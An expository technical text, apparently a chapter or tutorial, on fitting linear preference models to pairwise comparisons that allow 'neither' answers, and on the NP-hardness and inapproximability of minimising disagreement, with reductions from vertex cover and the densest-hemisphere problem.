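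| Added judgements | Equal scores | Threshold | Set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of F and G | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Neither of F and G, neither of F and G⁺, G⁺ over G | No fit | Fits | Fits |
| The same, plus neither of F and G⁺⁺, G⁺⁺ over G⁺ | No fit | No fit | Fits |
| Neither of G and G⁺ | No fit | Fits | No fit |
| Neither of B and E | No fit | No fit | No fit |

In the fourth row, G⁺ is identical to G except that it helps slightly more people. Every weight vector that fits the comparisons values people helped, so they all score G⁺ higher. If the donor doesn't notice the improvement and says neither is better, a set of weights can't reproduce that answer, but the threshold model can. Covering both kinds of "neither" requires either knowing which kind each answer is or combining the two models.

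A set of weights can also represent a learner's uncertainty about a donor whose own weights are definite. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods in which one alternative is "necessarily preferred" when every model compatible with the person's statements ranks it higher. The calculation is the same, but if the learner can't yet rank a pair, that isn't evidence that the donor finds the two options incomparable.

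Incomparability can also arise without disagreement between weights. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a rule with a veto, which counts one alternative as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls short by 2 or more on some criterion. Under this rule (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2) are incomparable, because the first falls short by 2 on the third criterion and the second does at least as well on only one. Such rules can produce intransitive verdicts, which a set of weights never does.

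### When the number of weight vectors is limited

The test may return two weight vectors for every incomparable pair, so a hundred such pairs could produce two hundred vectors. That is a poor description of someone torn between three aims, so we might ask whether three vectors are enough. With this limit, the pairs can no longer be handled separately, because for every incomparable pair, two of the same three vectors must disagree about which option is better.

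The case of two features is special because two weight vectors are enough whenever any set of them fits. The strict comparisons limit the fitting vectors to a range of directions. For each incomparable pair, the direction at which both options score equally lies strictly inside this range, so two vectors close enough to its opposite ends disagree about every such pair.

With three features, two vectors may not be enough. Suppose each programme serves one or two of three goals. The donor prefers a programme that serves all of another's goals and one more, and otherwise calls the pair incomparable. Some vector must then rank goal 1 alone above goals 2 and 3 together, and some vector must rank goal 2 alone above goals 1 and 3 together. These can't be the same vector. The first ranking would put goal 1 above goal 2, since goals 2 and 3 together rank above goal 2 alone, and the second would put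 goal 2 above goal 1 for the same reason. The same argument applies to goal 3, so the donor's answers require at least three vectors. The vectors (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3) are enough.

This is an example of order dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the preferences in a given partial order. A partial order here is a transitive set of strict preferences that may leave some pairs unranked. A computer can quickly decide whether two rankings are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete.

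Yannakakis's result carries over to weight vectors when the data can have any number of features. Given a finite partial order, we give each alternative its own weight, as in ranking without features, so that a weight vector can produce any ranking. We then record every ranked pair as a strict comparison and every other pair as incomparable. Three weight vectors fit these data exactly when three rankings reproduce the partial order, so the fitting problem is at least as hard as Yannakakis's. The fitting problem is also in NP, because a certificate can list which side of each incomparable pair each vector favours, and a separate linear programme for each vector can then check whether suitable weights exist.

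Settling for a few more rankings than necessary doesn't make the problem much easier. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, show that the smallest number of utility functions that can represent a partial order equals its order dimension. They cite a result that, for n alternatives and any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number within a factor of about n¹⁻ᵋ. The result assumes that NP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in expected polynomial time. Since the order dimension never exceeds n, a factor of n is trivial, and polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee only slightly better.

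Drago and colleagues give a fast method that finds a set of rankings, though the set may be larger than necessary. The method divides the alternatives into as few chains as possible, where a chain is a list in which every alternative is ranked relative to every other. For each chain, it then builds a complete ranking that places the chain's members above everything incomparable to them. Two incomparable alternatives are always in different chains, so they appear in opposite orders in the two corresponding rankings. The number of rankings equals the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable alternatives, which can be far more than needed. If a hundred alternatives are all incomparable, the method produces a hundred rankings, although any ranking and its reverse would be enough.

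These hardness results don't apply when the number of features is fixed. Each judgement defines a plane through the origin of the space of weight vectors, and all the weights in a region between the planes give the same answers. With n features and N judgements, the number of regions grows no faster than Nⁿ⁻¹. Listing the regions and trying every choice of three therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed n. Even so, fifty judgements about alternatives with three features can create 2,452 regions and about 2.5 billion ways to choose three of them.

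### Adding probabilities

Real donors don't answer consistently, so many methods predict the probability of each answer instead of a definite verdict. The usual measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, which adds up minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each actual answer. Ideally, this total is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a computer that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at an inferior fit.

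In their 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues show that incomparability rules this out. They suppose that a person scores each alternative separately on several objectives, and write δ for the list of differences in these scores between two alternatives. Their requirements concern which answer should be most likely in extreme cases:

- If one alternative is better by an unlimited amount on every objective, a preference for it should be most likely.
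- If all the differences tend to zero, indifference should be most likely.
- If the differences grow without limit in opposite directions on different objectives, incomparability should be most likely.

They prove that, with two or more objectives, no model can meet these requirements and also make the negative logarithms of all four probabilities convex in δ.

One way to see why is to consider pairs with δ = (s, −s), where one alternative gains on one objective exactly what it loses on the other. A convex function of s that stays bounded as s goes to both minus infinity and plus infinity must be constant. So if the probability of an answer stays away from zero in both directions, convexity forces that probability to be the same for every s.

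At both ends, incomparability is the most likely of the four answers, so its probability there exceeds 1/4. Its negative logarithm is convex and bounded above at both ends, so the probability must be a constant, c. At s = 0, indifference is more likely than incomparability, so c is less than 1/2. The probability of indifference falls from above c in the middle to below c at the ends. Its negative logarithm is also convex, and a convex function that has started to rise can't level off, so this probability tends to zero. The probabilities of the two strict preferences therefore add up to 1 − c in the limit at each end. Each is less than c, so each is at least 1 − 2c in the limit, which is positive. By convexity they too are constant. The probability of indifference must then also be constant, which contradicts its fall. With more than two objectives, the same argument works along any line on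 which some of them conflict.

This shows that the standard reason for expecting an easy fit no longer applies, but it doesn't prove that fitting such models is NP-hard. The linear-programming test avoided the difficulty because it checked only whether vectors existed on both sides of each pair, with no limit on the number of vectors.

Drago and colleagues then propose a multi-objective version of the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model in which the probability of preferring one alternative is the logistic function of the difference in scores. For d objectives, their version gives each answer a strength:

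| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| First better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Second better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ√d · std(δ) + β |

The term std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when one objective favours the first alternative much more than another does. The constants α and β set the person's general readiness to answer "equally good" or "incomparable", and γ sets their sensitivity to conflict between objectives. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With one objective, removing the "incomparable" answer gives an older model with ties, and removing "equally good" as well gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

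For example, take two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If δ = (0, 0), the most likely answer is "equally good", with a probability of 48 per cent. If δ = (4, −4), the total difference is again zero, but "incomparable" now has a probability of 78 per cent. So this model can distinguish a near tie from a conflict between the objectives. If δ = (4, 4), the first alternative wins with a probability of 94 per cent.

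The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of conflict because it ignores which alternative each objective favours. With γ = 2 and δ = (10, 1), the model's most likely answer is "incomparable", even though the first alternative is better on both objectives. Drago and colleagues can exclude such cases by limiting γ, but with more than three objectives, no value of γ satisfies both this limit and their other requirements.

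For fitting, Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features. Only the pairs that people call incomparable can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex. With two objectives, the conflict term for each of these pairs is proportional to |δ₁ − δ₂|, so the problem becomes convex if we fix which of the two differences, δ₁ or δ₂, is larger for every such pair. When the number of features is also fixed, the number of possible combinations grows only polynomially with the number of incomparable pairs. With two features and N incomparable pairs, at most 2N of the 2ᴺ combinations can occur. Solving one convex problem for each possible combination gives the global minimum whenever it exists. For three or more objectives, the conflict term no longer splits up in this way, and they leave finding an efficient method as an open problem.

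More data may not eliminate the error of a method that stops at a local minimum. The bound that Drago and colleagues prove for this error includes a term proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", and that term doesn't shrink as the data grow. Even a perfect fit may not determine the objectives. With two objectives, sufficiently varied comparisons determine them up to swapping their labels and rescaling the difference between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can give the same probabilities for every answer, although the objectives in each set add up to the same total.

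## Why is it hard to minimise disagreement when no model fits?

When no weights fit every comparison, every linear model contradicts at least one. Deciding whether some linear model has at most k disagreements is NP-complete, even if every judgement is a strict comparison. The proof translates a well-known hard graph problem into a list of comparisons. That list contains many cycles, but the problem stays hard even when no alternative appears in more than one comparison, which makes cycles impossible.

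### Checking a proposed answer

The question is in NP because a list of at most k comparisons to give up certifies a yes answer if some weights fit the rest, which a linear programme can check.

*The densest hemisphere problem* (Johnson and Preparata, 1978) uses the weights themselves as the certificate. This also works because if a linear programme has a solution, it has one whose numbers are fractions with only polynomially many digits.

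### Feedback arc sets

The hardness half of the proof needs only data in which each alternative has its own feature, so that its score is that feature's weight. An algorithm that minimised disagreement for all linear models would also work on these data sets, so if they are hard, the general problem is hard.

Draw an arrow from the preferred alternative to the other one for each comparison. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves the graph without cycles. The fewest disagreements that any weights can achieve equals the size of the smallest feedback arc set. The argument, which Alon (2006), in *Ranking tournaments*, gives for orderings, has two halves:

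- Take any weights with no two equal, and rank the alternatives by weight. Each disagreement is an arrow that points up the ranking. If we remove these arrows, all the others point down, and a path that only goes down can't return to its start. The disagreements therefore form a feedback arc set.
- Take any feedback arc set and remove it. The remaining arrows contain no cycle, so topological sorting produces a ranking that agrees with all of them. Weights that decrease along this ranking can disagree only with the removed arrows.

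The first half assumed that no two weights are equal, but ties never reduce disagreement. If some weights are equal, we can separate them with tiny changes. Every comparison the model already reproduced has a positive weighted sum, which stays positive if the changes are small enough. Tied comparisons already counted as disagreements, so the total can't go up.

Requiring non-negative weights doesn't make the problem easier either. Adding the same constant to every weight adds that constant to every alternative's score, so the differences between scores stay the same. A large enough constant makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The problem is therefore just as hard for the narrower class of models that Ge and colleagues study.

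A pair of opposite comparisons, "x over y" and "y over x", is easy to deal with because any ranking contradicts exactly one of them. In *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007) use this fact to delete such pairs at the outset, and each deletion lowers the minimum disagreement by one. Longer cycles are harder because a single comparison may belong to many of them.

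*On the complexity of counting feedback arc sets* (2019) notes that deciding whether a graph has a feedback arc set of at most k arrows is one of the 21 problems Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Citing that result would complete the proof, but Karp's reduction is short and shows why the problem is hard.

### From vertex cover to comparisons

The reduction starts from vertex cover, another of Karp's 21 problems. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The problem is to decide whether a given graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices.

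Given such a graph, we build a list of comparisons:

1. For each vertex v, create two alternatives, v-in and v-out.
2. For each vertex v, record the comparison "v-in over v-out". Call this a vertex comparison.
3. For each edge between u and v, record "u-out over v-in" and "v-out over u-in". Call these edge comparisons.

A graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges becomes 200 alternatives and 700 comparisons, so the list is quick to write out. We must now show that k guards are enough exactly when some ranking has at most k disagreements.

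Suppose first that k guards are enough. We give up the vertex comparison for each guarded vertex. In the original comparisons, the only arrow leaving v-in goes to v-out, and the arrows leaving v-out go only to the "in" alternatives of v's neighbours. Any cycle therefore alternates between the two kinds of comparison, and so uses the vertex comparisons of two neighbouring vertices. At least one of those vertices has a guard, so giving up its comparison breaks the cycle. No cycles remain, so some ranking disagrees with at most k comparisons.

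Conversely, suppose that giving up some k comparisons breaks every cycle. If one of them is an edge comparison, say u-out over v-in, we can replace it with the vertex comparison v-in over v-out. Every cycle that uses the first arrow arrives at v-in and must leave by the second, so the replacement breaks at least as many cycles. After all the replacements, we are giving up at most k comparisons, and all of them are vertex comparisons. Each edge between u and v creates the cycle

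u-in → u-out → v-in → v-out → u-in.

We must have given up the vertex comparison for u or the one for v, as *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) points out for a modified form of the reduction. The vertices whose comparisons we gave up therefore cover every edge.

A fast algorithm for minimising disagreement would therefore solve vertex cover quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Every feature is 0 or 1, and the weights can always be whole numbers from 1 to the number of alternatives, so the difficulty doesn't come from numerical precision.

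### A worked example

The smallest interesting graph is a triangle with vertices X, Y and Z, each joined to the other two. It produces six alternatives and nine comparisons:

| Part of the triangle | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Vertices | X-in over X-out; Y-in over Y-out; Z-in over Z-out |
| Edge between X and Y | X-out over Y-in; Y-out over X-in |
| Edge between Y and Z | Y-out over Z-in; Z-out over Y-in |
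| Edge between X and Z | X-out over Z-in; Z-out over X-in |

One guard can't cover a triangle, because the edge opposite the guard has none. Two guards can, for example at X and Y. Giving up X-in over X-out and Y-in over Y-out leaves seven comparisons, and the following ranking reproduces all of them:

X-out, Y-out, Z-in, Z-out, X-in, Y-in.

With the weights 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, the linear model has two disagreements. One disagreement isn't enough, because each of the three edges gives a cycle. A vertex comparison belongs to two of these cycles and an edge comparison to only one, so removing any single comparison leaves at least one cycle.

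The reduction preserves the minimum but not the number of ways to achieve it. The triangle has three covers of size two, while its comparisons have nine feedback arc sets of that size. For instance, after we give up X-in over X-out, one cycle remains, and we can break it at any of its four comparisons. *A Compendium of Subset Search Problems and Reductions* (2025) uses a version with extra arrows, in which each edge creates nine cycles, to preserve the number of solutions as well. The simpler version is sufficient for deciding whether k disagreements are enough.

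### Comparing every pair once

The triangle's data include only nine of the fifteen possible pairs, which leaves open whether the learner could find the best ranking quickly if a person judged every pair. A data set with exactly one strict comparison for every pair is called a tournament, after competitions in which everyone plays everyone else.

Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that the problem remains NP-hard for tournaments. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman came close to proving it, with a reduction that relied on random choices. Alon, and separately Charbit and colleagues, then found reductions that needed no random choices.

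Both proofs start with an arbitrary set of comparisons and fill in the missing pairs in a way that hardly affects which ranking is best. Charbit and colleagues replace each of the n alternatives with a large number, c, of copies in a fixed order. If the data rank x above y, every copy of x ranks above every copy of y. If the data don't compare x and y, the c² comparisons between their copies go in both directions, in a pattern chosen so that every ranking contradicts very nearly half of them.

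This pattern comes from labelling the copies of each alternative with the subsets of a small set. The direction of the comparison between two copies depends on whether their labels share an even or odd number of members. Any two different copies of x have the same result against exactly half of the copies of y, so fitting a ranking to one copy's comparisons does little to fit the others'. Alon instead uses a pattern from number theory, in which i ranks above j if i − j leaves the same remainder as a square number when divided by a suitable prime.

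Let F be the fewest disagreements for the original data, g the number of pairs that the data don't compare, and M the fewest disagreements for the completed tournament. Keeping all copies of each alternative together, in the best order for the original data, costs c²F disagreements plus about c²/2 for each of the g missing pairs. No ranking can do much better. If we pick one copy of each alternative, we get a replica of the original data, in which any ranking has at least F disagreements. There are cⁿ ways to pick the copies, and each comparison between copies of different alternatives occurs in cⁿ⁻² of them, so the total is at least c²F. The fillers again add about c²/2 per missing pair. With enough copies, the errors in these estimates are small enough to give

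F + g/2 − 1/2 < M/c² < F + g/2 + 1/2.

So once M is known, rounding M/c² − g/2 to the nearest whole number gives F. A fast algorithm for tournaments would therefore solve the problem for all data sets.

The number of copies needed is polynomial but large. Charbit and colleagues use at least 64n⁶. For the triangle's six alternatives, their formula gives 16,777,216 copies of each, or about 100 million alternatives in total. The reduction is impractical to run, and it gives little indication of how hard a tournament with thirty alternatives is in practice. But it shows that complete data alone doesn't make the exact minimum easy to find, unless P = NP. Complete data does make it easier to get near the minimum, as *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) showed.

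### Hard data without cycles

So far, the features have only named the alternatives. Real features carry information, and practitioners often rely on them when a ranking problem is too hard. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* describes a learner who does this by assuming that the order depends on a linear function of known features and running a support vector machine on all the pairs. But this method replaces the number of disagreements with another quantity. Minimising the number of disagreements is still hard under the linear assumption, even when the comparisons have no cycles.

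We can show this with the triangle again. We give each of the nine comparisons its own pair of alternatives, so there are eighteen alternatives and none appears twice. Each alternative keeps its six features and gets a seventh, the number of its comparison from 1 to 9, which is the same for both alternatives in a pair. All eighteen feature vectors are now different. There are no cycles, so a model that can give each alternative any score would fit all nine comparisons.

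A linear model still can't fit all nine comparisons. The seventh feature cancels when we subtract one alternative from the other, so the nine difference vectors are the same as before with a zero added at the end. Any choice of weights therefore reproduces the same comparisons as before, and the minimum is still two disagreements. The same change works for every data set, so minimising disagreement for linear models is NP-complete even for data without cycles.

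When every comparison has its own pair of alternatives, the difference vectors can be any nonzero vectors. Scaling each one to length 1 makes it a point on a sphere without changing the sign of its weighted sum. Each weight vector w defines a hemisphere centred on its direction, and the model reproduces the comparisons whose points lie strictly inside that hemisphere. Minimising disagreement therefore means finding the hemisphere that contains the most points, which is the densest-hemisphere problem.

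According to Johnson and Preparata, the densest hemisphere problem apparently came from political science. Each point represents a voter's preferences on several issues, and the centre of the densest hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to support. They proved that the problem is NP-complete if the number of dimensions can vary, whether or not points on the edge of the hemisphere count as inside. For preference data, counting them would mean treating ties as agreement while forbidding all-zero weights, so the problem is hard however we count ties.

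Their proof doesn't mention rankings. It starts from maximum 2-satisfiability, in which we choose true or false for each of p variables and try to satisfy at least N of s clauses. Each clause names two variables and asks for at least one of them to have a stated value, such as "the first is true or the third is false". In preference data the same comparison can occur several times, which allows a shorter version of the proof. Use one feature for each variable and one extra reference feature, and include these difference vectors:

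| Difference vectors | Entry for a variable | Entry for the reference feature | Copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, two per variable | 1 in one, −1 in the other | 1 | (p + 1)(s + 1) |
| Choices, two per variable | 4 in one, −4 in the other | −2 | s + 1 |
| Clauses, one per clause | 4 if the clause asks for true, −4 if it asks for false | 1 | 1 |

A positive weight on a variable's feature stands for "true" and a negative one for "false". If an assignment satisfies N clauses, we can build a model from it by giving each variable's feature a matching weight of 1 or −1 and the reference feature a weight of 1.5. The limits then have weighted sums of 2.5 and 0.5, so the model reproduces all of them. The two choices for each variable have sums of 1 and −7, so it reproduces one of each pair. A clause has a sum of 9.5 if both its conditions hold, 1.5 if one does and −6.5 if neither does, so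 the model reproduces the N satisfied clauses.

Now suppose that some weights reproduce at least this many comparisons. They must reproduce every limit, because each has so many copies that missing one would lose more comparisons than the others could make up. The reference weight r is then positive. The two choices for a variable add up to a vector whose weighted sum is −4r, so the model can reproduce at most one of them. It must reproduce exactly one for every variable, because missing both would lose more comparisons than all the clauses could make up, so each variable's weight must be larger than r/2 in absolute value. If neither of a clause's conditions holds, its weighted sum is below −4r + r = −3r, and the model can't reproduce it. At least N clauses must therefore have a condition that holds, which gives the assignment we wanted.

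Johnson and Preparata use many slightly different vectors instead of exact copies, so that all the points on the sphere are distinct. Each coordinate is −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 4, so here too the difficulty doesn't come from complicated numbers.

The number of features matters much more. For a fixed number of dimensions d, Johnson and Preparata's algorithm finds the densest hemisphere of N points in time that grows like Nᵈ⁻¹ log N. With two features, it amounts to sorting the directions around a circle and sweeping through them while keeping count. They recommend the method for d up to about 4. With ten features and a thousand comparisons, N⁹ is 10²⁷.

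### Allowing "neither" doesn't help

Letting the donor answer "neither", or using several sets of weights, can't remove the worst-case difficulty of minimising disagreement. A data set in which the donor never says "neither" is still a valid input, so an algorithm for the richer problem would also have to solve the triangle and every other set of strict comparisons.

This argument relies on the fact that a set of weight vectors can't reproduce more strict comparisons than a single vector can. A set W ranks x above y only if every vector in W gives x the higher score. Each vector in W therefore reproduces all the strict comparisons that W does, and perhaps others, so keeping only one of them never increases the number of disagreements. Under the weaker definition, which lets some of the vectors tie, the sum of the vectors in a finite W reproduces every strict comparison that W does, because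 the vectors that don't tie all favour the better alternative.

A threshold doesn't reduce disagreement with strict comparisons either. It requires w · d > t with t ≥ 0, so lowering t to zero never reduces the number of comparisons the model reproduces. For all these models, the minimum number of disagreements with a set of strict comparisons is the same as for a single linear model without a threshold. The problem also remains in NP, because a list of the judgements to give up can again serve as a certificate, and the exact-fit tests for thresholds and sets of weights run in polynomial time.

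Someone could go back to the donor and ask whether some of the comparisons should have been "neither". That may produce data that a model fits exactly, but it changes the data. With a fixed set of judgements, deciding which to reclassify as "neither" is the same kind of choice as deciding which to give up.

### Why zero disagreements is the easy case

When every comparison must hold, the learner only has to choose the weights. The exact fits form a convex set. If two sets of weights fit every comparison, so does their sum, because adding two positive numbers gives a positive number. The ellipsoid method depends on this convexity when it discards all the weights on the wrong side of a violated comparison.

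This reasoning fails if the model is allowed to contradict even one comparison. For the donor's data, the weights (5, 2) disagree only with E over B, and the weights (2, 3) disagree only with D over C, but their sum, (7, 5), disagrees with both. The best weights lie in two separate regions with worse weights between them. A violated comparison also no longer rules out any weights, because the best model may violate it too.

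Two separate regions are not an obstacle when there are only two features, because a sweep around the circle visits every region. Allowing a small, fixed number of disagreements, k, is not hard either. With a thousand comparisons, we can test k = 1 by leaving out each comparison in turn and solving a thousand linear programmes. For k = 2 there are 499,500 pairs to leave out. For k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and k can grow with the data. All the difficulty lies in choosing which comparisons to leave out, because finding the weights after that is easy.

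Other problems also become harder when not all the constraints can be met. In 2-satisfiability, deciding whether all the clauses can hold together is quick, but finding the largest number that can is NP-hard. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2016) discusses equations in which each unknown is 0 or 1 and only the parity of a sum matters. Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one unknown at a time, quickly finds an exact solution if there is one. But Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish lists in which 99 per cent of the equations can hold together from lists in which at most 51 per cent can.

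Minimising disagreement was shown to be hard before linear programming was shown to be solvable in polynomial time. Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, an introduction to a reprint of his 1972 paper, recalls his frustration at being unable to classify linear programming. In 1978, Johnson and Preparata could say only that finding a hemisphere containing all the points was equivalent to linear programming and "may well be simpler" than their problem. The polynomial-time proof, which used the ellipsoid method, appeared the following year.

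The two problems also differ in what a learner can prove about the answer. If no exact fit exists, Gordan's theorem guarantees that the learner can prove it with a cycle, a few comparisons whose difference vectors cancel out. Five cycles, no two of which share a comparison, would prove that at least five disagreements are unavoidable, since every model disagrees with at least one comparison in each cycle. But there aren't always enough such cycles. In the triangle's data, every cycle uses at least two of the three vertex comparisons, so any two cycles overlap. Separate cycles therefore prove only that at least one disagreement is unavoidable, although the minimum is two.

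Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, study a special class of tournaments in which the two numbers are always equal, even if some comparisons count more than others, and give polynomial-time algorithms for finding both the best ranking and the separate cycles. For general data, nobody knows of a type of short certificate that can always prove what the minimum is. If one existed, every problem in NP would also have short certificates for its "no" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

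## How close to the minimum can a computer get?

A computer can easily find a linear model that reproduces half of the comparisons, but in the worst case it can't get close to the minimum disagreement. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a model that reproduces even 51 per cent of the comparisons, including on data where some model reproduces 99 per cent. The prospects are much better if the data include a comparison of every pair, if the alternatives have only a few features, or if the errors in the data are random.

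### Half is easy

If weights w produce no ties on the data, either w or −w reproduces at least half of the comparisons. This is because either w · d or −w · d is positive for each difference vector d, so every comparison agrees with one of the two. Weights drawn at random almost never produce a tie. In the donor's data, (5, 1) reproduces A over B and D over C, and (−5, −1) reproduces the other two judgements.

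The trick of replacing w with −w doesn't work if weights must be non-negative, because −w is then outside the class. There may be no allowed weights that reproduce even one of the comparisons. For example, no non-negative weights reproduce a comparison with difference vector (−1, −1), and a data set could consist entirely of such comparisons.

A model that agrees with half of the comparisons can still have far more disagreements than the minimum. Suppose the best model contradicts 10 of 1,000 comparisons. A model that contradicts 500 has just over half as many agreements as the best one, but fifty times as many disagreements. A guarantee about agreements can therefore be a very weak guarantee about disagreements.

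### Linear models

Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2009), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved that for linear classifiers, getting half the examples right is essentially the best possible guarantee. A linear classifier labels a single item "yes" when w · x, the weighted sum of the item's features, is at least some threshold θ, and "no" otherwise. Each example is an item paired with its correct answer.

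We can turn every example into a comparison by supposing that the donor compares each programme separately with keeping the money. Keeping the money has the value 0 for every feature. We add a constant feature, which is 1 for every programme and 0 for keeping the money. A programme x then gives the difference vector (x, 1) if the answer is yes and (−x, −1) if it is no. With the weights (w, −θ), the weighted sums are w · x − θ and θ − w · x. Apart from ties, the linear model reproduces a comparison exactly when the classifier gets the example right. Lowering θ very slightly removes the ties without losing a correct answer.

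Feldman and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to comparisons too. For any constant ε > 0, finding weights that reproduce a fraction 1/2 + ε of the data is NP-hard, even if some weights reproduce 1 − ε of it. With ε = 0.01, those fractions are 51 and 99 per cent. The problem remains NP-hard even when the rule that reproduces 99 per cent of the data is as simple as "yes if the programme is local, audited and cheap".

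According to Feldman and colleagues, Amaldi and Kann first showed that guaranteeing more than 261/262 of the best possible agreement is NP-hard. Later work lowered the fraction to 84/85, and two groups then independently lowered it to one half.

Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, sketch a simpler proof, under a stronger assumption, that shows where the one half comes from. In terms of comparisons, the difference vectors come in pairs,

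r + δu and −r + δu,

where r is random, u is fixed and δ is tiny. Whatever the weights, they almost always reproduce just one of the two. To reproduce both, w · r has to be smaller in size than δ(w · u), which means that the weights must cancel r almost perfectly. For the pair (100, 1) and (−100, 1), the first weight must be less than a hundredth of the second.

A model must therefore cancel many different random vectors at once to reproduce much more than half of the comparisons. The proof chooses these vectors so that only weights concentrated on a few features can cancel them, and the positions of those features give a partial solution to a hard puzzle. Some weights reproduce nearly all the comparisons if the puzzle has a nearly perfect solution, but no weights do noticeably better than half if it has no good solution.

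The theorem also rules out any guarantee of staying within a constant factor of the minimum number of disagreements. A method that always stayed within ten times the minimum, for example, would reproduce at least 90 per cent of the data whenever the best model reproduces 99 per cent. According to Daniely, the best guarantee known in 2016 was a factor of about n, the number of features.

### Rankings

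When the features only identify the alternatives, it is again easy to find a ranking that agrees with at least half the comparisons, because every comparison agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that doing better is probably hard. *Hardness of Approximation for Morse Matching* (2018) states their theorem as follows: if an efficient method could find a ranking that agrees with more than a fraction 1/2 + δ of the comparisons whenever some ranking agrees with a fraction 1 − δ of them, then the Unique Games Conjecture is false.

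The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which every variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. If all the rules can hold, a solution is easy to find by guessing one variable's value, following the rules to the others, and trying another guess if a rule is broken.

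Opinion on the Unique Games Conjecture has shifted. *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2013) mentions that it had been put in question by new algorithms that solve such puzzles in less than exponential time. Five years later, a series of papers went halfway towards a proof. Boaz Barak, until then a prominent doubter, called them "very strong evidence" for the conjecture in Phys.org's report *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). It remains unproved, and *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) still assumes it. Because the one-half limit for rankings depends on the conjecture, it is less certain than the limit for linear models with informative features, which needs only P ≠ NP.

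Rankings also allow better guarantees on the number of disagreements. For n alternatives, methods from the 1990s that start from a linear programme keep this number within a factor of roughly log n · log log n of the minimum. *Learning to Order Things* describes such methods as complex to implement and quite slow in practice.

### Learners that may use any rule

Trying to nearly match the best linear model with a more flexible rule doesn't help if that rule is a constant-degree polynomial. Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, proved that getting past one half is still NP-hard when the score may include interactions among up to d features, for any fixed d.

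If any rule is allowed, a table of the recorded answers reproduces a fixed data set perfectly, as long as no pair received opposite answers. The question is then whether a rule can also predict new comparisons from the same source.

Daniely showed that this is hard too, under an assumption about parity equations. In a random list of such equations, only about half can hold together. He assumes that no efficient method can tell such a list from one in which nearly all can hold. If each equation has K unknowns out of n, the best known methods need about n^(K/2) equations to tell them apart, and the assumption concerns much shorter lists. If it is true, no efficient learner can always beat a coin toss by even 1/nᶜ, for any constant c, however small the best linear model's error rate. This holds even if the best model separates most of the data by a reasonable margin.

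This assumption is considerably stronger than P ≠ NP, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out. They also cite a reason not to expect a proof from P ≠ NP alone soon: such a proof would imply a major advance in complexity theory.

### Good rankings in practice

The greedy method in *Learning to Order Things* builds a ranking from the top. For each alternative, it counts the comparisons that the alternative wins and subtracts those it loses. It places the alternative with the highest result next in the ranking, deletes that alternative's comparisons, and repeats.

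The final ranking agrees with at least half of the data because each step agrees with at least half of the comparisons it deletes. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the alternatives' wins minus losses add up to zero, and the highest difference can't be negative. The chosen alternative therefore wins at least as many of the remaining comparisons as it loses, and putting it first agrees with its wins and contradicts its losses.

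On the triangle's nine comparisons, the method starts with a tie between X-out, Y-out and Z-out, each with two wins and one loss. If it takes X-out and then Y-out, Z-in and Z-out are tied. It then ends with two disagreements, the minimum, if it takes Z-in next, or three if it takes Z-out.

The method can also do badly on data that some ranking fits perfectly. Suppose that 98 alternatives each beat c, c beats 100 others, and there are no other comparisons. The method puts c first, because c has a result of 2 (100 wins minus 98 losses) and no other alternative has more than 1. This contradicts 98 of the 198 comparisons, even though the full set contains no cycle.

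An improved version avoids this by first dividing the alternatives into groups, placing two alternatives in the same group if they lie on a common cycle. No cycle runs between groups, so a ranking can reproduce every comparison between them, and only the order within each group is left to find. For groups of up to about five alternatives, a computer can try every order.

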